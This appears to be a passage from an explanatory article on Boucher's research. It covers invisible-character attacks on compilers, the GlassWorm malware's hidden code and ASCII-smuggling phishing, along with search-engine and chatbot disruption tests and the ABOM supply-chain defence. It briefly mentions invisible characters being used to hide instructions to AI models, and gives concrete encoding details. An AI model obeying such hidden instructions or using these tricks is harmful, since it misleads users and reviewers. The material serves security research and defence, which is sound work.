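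Researchers have disputed the value of publishing security flaws for two decades. In the historical part of "Talking Trojan", Anderson recounts that Eric Rescorla argued in 2004, using data from 1988 to 2003, that publishing flaws did not clearly deplete them any faster. A year later, Ashish Arora and colleagues presented data showing that disclosure made companies patch significantly sooner. The language models are a difficult case for Boucher because attackers learned of the flaws from publication and most vendors did little in response. He could answer that silence would not have fixed the models either, and that users at least know to filter their input.

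Boucher criticizes bounty programs for paying for the wrong behavior. Companies typically pay nothing for flaws reported through CERT/CC, and they often restrict whom the researcher may tell while they work on a fix. A researcher who wants the money therefore has an incentive to report to each company separately and to delay or avoid telling everyone else. Projects that cannot afford bounties then have less time to prepare, and even the companies that pay may depend on those projects' unrepaired software. In *Talking Trojan* (2022), the Light Blue Touchpaper post announcing the paper, he called this misalignment potentially dangerous.

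Boucher and Anderson reported to the bounty programs before they learned of CERT/CC's service. They earned $11,232, and might have earned much less if they had gone to CERT/CC first. Boucher recommends that companies also pay for flaws reported through shared channels. Researchers would then no longer lose money by cooperating, but the proposal leaves open how companies should split the cost of a flaw that affects all of them.

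### Hidden characters in real attacks

Before the announcement, GitHub searched more than a billion code changes from January to mid-October 2021 for unclosed direction characters in comments and strings. It found 7,444, and Boucher judged 98.8% of the results to be false positives, many of them probably produced by poorly written software tools. The rest included JavaScript deliberately made hard to read and a security tool's own example of a similar trick. Rust's developers searched every package ever submitted to their public collection and found no attacks. Criminals had previously used direction characters mainly to disguise file names, making emailed programs look like harmless documents.

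In October 2025, the firm Koi Security reported GlassWorm, malware that hid code from reviewers and spread by itself among programmers. It arrived in extensions for Visual Studio Code. People downloaded these extensions more than 35,000 times from a public marketplace. According to SecurityWeek, the malware stole passwords and access keys for programmers' accounts, targeted 49 cryptocurrency extensions and used the stolen accounts to infect more software.

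GlassWorm used a technique related to Trojan Source but different from it. According to Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security*, it used variation selectors, invisible characters that normally specify which version of a symbol to display. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so they can store any data. To decode most of them, the malware subtracted hexadecimal E0100 from the code point and added 16. U+E0154, for example, gives 100, the code for the letter d. In this way, the malware turned 6,492 invisible characters into a working program.

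Trojan Source changes how visible code appears, whereas GlassWorm stored invisible code that other code had to decode and run. Endor Labs notes that Trojan Source had led GitHub and many editors to warn about suspicious characters, but that common tools still overlooked variation selectors. The attackers may have chosen variation selectors for that reason, or simply because they needed to hide a whole program, which they could not do by reordering a few visible lines.

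A phishing campaign in 2026 was closer to "Bad Characters". Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) described it on Microsoft's security blog, in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*. They wrote that attackers used invisible characters to disguise words from email filters. People had previously used the same characters to hide instructions to AI models. According to The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026), the campaign sent up to 2.37 million emails on a weekday and split up the financial words that filters look for.

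## 2023 to 2026: search engines, software records, the finished thesis and work in industry

After compilers, Boucher turned to search engines. Someone selling a fake medicine could replace one letter of its name with a lookalike on his websites and in his social media posts. A cautious reader might then copy the name from a post into a search engine to check it. If the engine compares stored characters, only the seller's pages will match, and they will fill the first page of results. Boucher pointed out on his group's blog that the seller can also hide these pages from regulators, who would search for the name in its normal spelling.

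*Boosting Big Brother* (2023) tested this attack on Google, Microsoft's Bing and Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine. Boucher, Shumailov and Anderson wrote it with Luca Pajola and Mauro Conti of the University of Padua, who had published the earlier attack with invisible characters. The paper won the Best Paper Award at RAID 2023, a security conference in Hong Kong. Boucher did most of the work, while Pajola measured the effect on ordinary web searches and proposed definitions for the scores.

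The title refers to George Orwell's *1984*, in which the government rewrites old documents when the country changes sides in a war. A propagandist who controls search results would not need to rewrite the documents.

In his thesis, Boucher gives an example from the start of the research. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same words with 250 invisible zero-width joiners added returned none. He says this was the case before he disclosed the flaw, which implies that Google then fixed it. Google handled joiners almost perfectly in the later tests, which is consistent with a fix.

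### Tests on three search engines

The researchers could not put text directly into Google's or Bing's index, so they built a website and asked both companies to index it. They took 100 random articles from Simple Wikipedia, an edition in basic English, and published each in eight versions, one normal and seven with hidden changes. After a year of trying, they had not got Google to index every page. Bing indexed even fewer, although they set up a second copy of the site.

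They then tested hiding and surfacing, both of which would be useful to a seller of fake medicine. To test hiding, they searched for an article by its normal title among pages with one kind of change, and counted a success if the altered article was missing from the first page of results. To test surfacing, they searched the whole site for the altered title and counted a success if the first page included the article with the same alteration.

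| Change to the text | Google: hidden | Google: surfaced | Bing: hidden | Bing: surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39% | 2% | 98% |
| Zero-width space | 100% | 45% | 100% | 87% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% | 45% | 100% | 93% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| Homoglyphs | 100% | 97% | 100% | 71% |
| Right-to-left override | 100% | 98% | 79% | 100% |
| Backspace | 100% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
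| Delete character | 96% | 18% | 71% | 57% |

On Google, homoglyphs and overrides achieved both goals almost every time. Boucher and colleagues suspect that the figure for normal text was only 39% because Google treated the normal version and the two with joiners or non-joiners as duplicates and showed one at random. Bing seemed to have no defense against any of the changes, though its results are less certain because it had indexed few pages.

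Elasticsearch runs on the user's own computer, so the researchers could index all 224,219 articles. Every change hid the articles from normal searches, and every change surfaced them 99% of the time except the zero-width space, which surfaced them 0% of the time. The researchers concluded that Elasticsearch ignores this character in queries, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a variant with zero-width spaces only in the titles also surfaced 99% of the articles.

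The Google and Bing tests were easier than a real attack in two ways. The searches covered only the researchers' own site, so the altered pages did not compete with pages from other sites. The researchers also changed the whole text, for example by replacing every letter with a randomly chosen lookalike, while the seller in the example changes a single letter. A reader might notice changes that extensive.

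A further test used the open web. The researchers took 100 questions from a public dataset, inserted between one and nine hidden changes at random positions and compared the results with those for the normal question. If S is the set of normal results and S′ the set for the altered question, the disruption score is

1 − |S ∩ S′| / |S|.

If two of ten normal results remain, the score is 0.8. With nine changes, overrides scored 0.99 on Google and 0.98 on Bing, while homoglyphs scored 0.77 and 0.88. Joiners scored only 0.02 on Google. A single change often had less effect, probably because most of the question was still intact. The test used whole questions, and a single change might matter more in a search for a drug name, which is usually one word.

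Some of the pages that Bing returned for altered questions, including a damaged PDF from NASA, had spaces or hyphens between the letters of their text. The breaks look like formatting accidents. The researchers did not check whether anyone was already using the attack.

### Chatbots, summaries and plagiarism

The researchers also gave the altered article titles to Bing's chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, and to Google's Bard. They applied the disruption score to the web sources each chatbot cited. Overrides changed all the sources on both chatbots. Homoglyphs changed 93% on Bing and 100% on Bard, and the other methods changed between 18% and 40%.

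These scores from 2023 show that an attacker could disrupt an answer, but not that he could make the chatbot cite a page he had planted. The study of altered homework questions found that by 2026 chatbots had become much harder to fool with homoglyphs.

The researchers also ran two smaller experiments on related tools. In the first, they hid changes in 500 news articles and had three models summarize them. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap with summaries of the unaltered articles averaged about 0.1 for the model they had used to choose the changes and stayed below 0.2 for the other two. In the second, they pasted 50 altered quotations into the plagiarism checker of the writing assistant Grammarly, and it detected none.

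### Defenses for search

Boucher and colleagues notified the companies before publishing. The simplest defense they propose is to highlight suspicious characters in the search box or show a warning. This works better for search than for most language software, because the user is usually looking at the screen and can retype the word.

The more thorough defense is to clean the text, as Boucher's group had already recommended for language models. A search engine would have to clean both the pages and the queries. If it cleaned only the queries, a page with an altered name would become hard for anyone to find, even people who copied the altered name.

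An attacker needs victims who copy the name, or click a link that searches for it, and then trust the first results. The authors argue that a disinformation campaign can succeed even if only some people do this, which is plausible, but they did not test it on people.

### The Automatic Bill of Materials

Boucher's last doctoral project was a defense against software supply chain attacks. After such an attack, every company that uses software has to find out which of its programs contain the compromised component. Boucher (2023) presented the project at Cambridge on 5 December 2023, using SolarWinds and Log4j as examples. In the SolarWinds case, attackers planted code in a widely used network management product. Log4j is a component used in many Java programs that was found to have a flaw.

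The usual answer is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the names and versions of a program's components. A US executive order of 2021 requires the government's suppliers to provide one. But the lists are often wrong. Boucher cites a study of Java software in which several major tools detected fewer than half of the components. Some software has no version numbers, and a developer may not know what is inside a component that someone else compiled.

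In *Automatic Bill of Materials*, Boucher and Anderson (2023) proposed that the compiler itself should record a program's contents. Their method, ABOM, relies on the fact that a company responding to an attack only needs to check whether a program contains one particular file, and does not need a full list.

In ABOM, the compiler calculates a 36-bit hash of each source file, a number that serves as the file's fingerprint. It stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a table of 2¹⁸ = 262,144 bits that all start at 0. To add a file, it splits the hash into two 18-bit numbers and sets the bits at those two positions to 1. To look up a file, a user calculates its hash and checks the same positions. If either bit is 0, the compiler never added the file. If both are 1, it probably did, although other files may have set those bits.

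When a program includes a compiled component, the compiler merges the component's table with the program's by setting every bit that is 1 in either. The record therefore covers components of components. The compiler puts this record inside the finished program because Boucher expects that some software makers would never distribute it as a separate file.

After an attack, the maker of the poisoned component publishes the hash of every version of the bad file. Users, or more likely their antivirus software, then check their programs for those hashes.

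### Size and false alarms

ABOM puts up to about 1,028 files in one table. At that point, the share of bits set to 1 is

1 − (1 − 1/262,144)^(2 × 1,028) ≈ 0.0078.

A file that is not in the program causes a false alarm if both of its bits happen to be 1. The chance of this is 0.0078², or about 1 in 16,384. Boucher chose the limit by comparing it with an American's lifetime odds of being struck by lightning, which he gives as 1 in 15,300.

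The table is 32,768 bytes, but more than 99% of it is zeros, so it compresses to about 2,160 bytes, or 2.1 bytes per file. A program with 10,000 source files needs ten tables, which compress to about 21 kilobytes in total. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tables and is about 1 in 1,600 with ten.

The Bloom filter may not be worth the false alarms. A plain list of the same 36-bit hashes would take 4.5 bytes per file, or 45 kilobytes for 10,000 files, and its chance of a false alarm would be about 1 in 7 million. The filter is quick to search and easy to merge, but the list would be only 24 kilobytes larger than the filter, which would hardly matter in a program of that size.

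### Test builds

Boucher wrote a tool that adds the record while running the compiler Clang, and tried it on three well-known open-source projects.

| Project | Size of record | Growth of program | Build time without | Build time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 992 bytes | 0.11% | 635 s | 1,869 s |
| cURL (data transfer) | 3,912 bytes | 2.04% | 65 s | 186 s |
| GNU Core Utilities (107 small programs) | 693 bytes on average | 0.53% on average | 137 s | 600 s |

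The records were small, but the builds took about three to four times as long. Boucher says this is because the tool reads every source file a second time and writes temporary files. He expects most of the delay to disappear if the compiler creates the records itself, and he built a modified version of the LLVM compiler that does this. He published build times only for the slower tool, so it is still unclear how much the modified compiler slows builds.

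OpenSSL's repository contained 3,133 source files, but a 992-byte record corresponds to only about 400 files. The main program probably used only some of the code, or got the rest from separate libraries with their own records.

### Limits

ABOM works only if the people who compile the software are honest, because a malicious publisher could leave files out of the record. Digital signatures can stop others from altering the record later. The record also has gaps wherever a component came without its own record, so the method needs wide adoption. Boucher wants compilers to produce the records by default because he thinks any scheme that depends on extra effort by every developer will fail.

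The short hashes are another weakness. An attacker could make a poisoned file with the same hash as the clean one in about 2³⁶ (69 billion) attempts, which is feasible on modern computers. ABOM could then not tell the two files apart, and a search for the poisoned file would also flag programs that contain the clean one. Boucher thinks such an attack is unlikely because the file would look strange to a reviewer. But the attacker could get a new hash for each attempt by changing a few invisible characters in a comment, and Boucher's own work had shown how easily reviewers miss such characters.

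Boucher's claim in the thesis abstract that ABOM can detect "all naturally occurring" vulnerabilities used in supply chain attacks is too strong. If a developer copies a flawed file and changes even one space, the hash changes, so a search for the published hash will almost certainly miss the copy. Programs distributed as source code, as many in Python and JavaScript are, have no compiled file to hold the record.

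Boucher does not claim that ABOM meets the US government's requirements, which include naming each component and its supplier. A company could supply an SBOM for compliance and use ABOM for quick searches. ABOM's closest competitor, OmniBOR, puts only one summary hash in the program, so a user needs other files to look anything up.

He also suggests that machine learning developers could store a hash of every item of training data in the same kind of table. They could later check whether they had trained a model on a particular item without keeping the whole dataset. He leaves this to future research.

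### The thesis

Boucher submitted his thesis in December 2023, and the university published it in May 2024, two months after Anderson's death. He argues that almost all software relies on the same standards for storing text, so a weakness in them can cause failures in systems as different as translators, search engines and compilers. His attacks support this well, since they use the same few kinds of hidden character against all three. ABOM fits the argument less closely, because it defends against supply chain attacks in general and would be just as useful if hidden characters were not a threat.

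The thesis draws on five of the eight papers that Boucher lists from his doctorate. It leaves out "When Vision Fails" (the paper on accent marks) and two others from 2023. He wrote *If It's Provably Secure, It Probably Isn't* with Anderson, about why it is hard to learn from failed security proofs. He also wrote *Threat Models over Space and Time*, a case study of threats to encrypted messaging apps, with seven others led by Partha Das Chowdhury.

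### Work at Microsoft

Public statements about Boucher's job are brief. On an undated Cambridge web page from when he was Anderson's student, he wrote that he also worked for Microsoft, "where I put security knowledge into practice".

Stajano's list of Anderson's students records the affiliation, but neither the list nor this page gives his job title, his team or the products he worked on. The latest dated profile accompanies the Scholarly Communication podcast episode *Think Security, Write Security* of 28 December 2024, in which he discussed "Bad Characters". The show notes introduce him as a PhD from Cambridge's computer science department and mention no employer. His role after the doctorate is therefore unconfirmed, as is whether he still works at Microsoft in December 2026.

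His employment at Microsoft is relevant to the search paper, which tested Microsoft's Bing but listed only Cambridge as his institution. There is no sign that he favored his employer, since the paper reported that Bing had little or no protection, while Google at least handled joiners and non-joiners.
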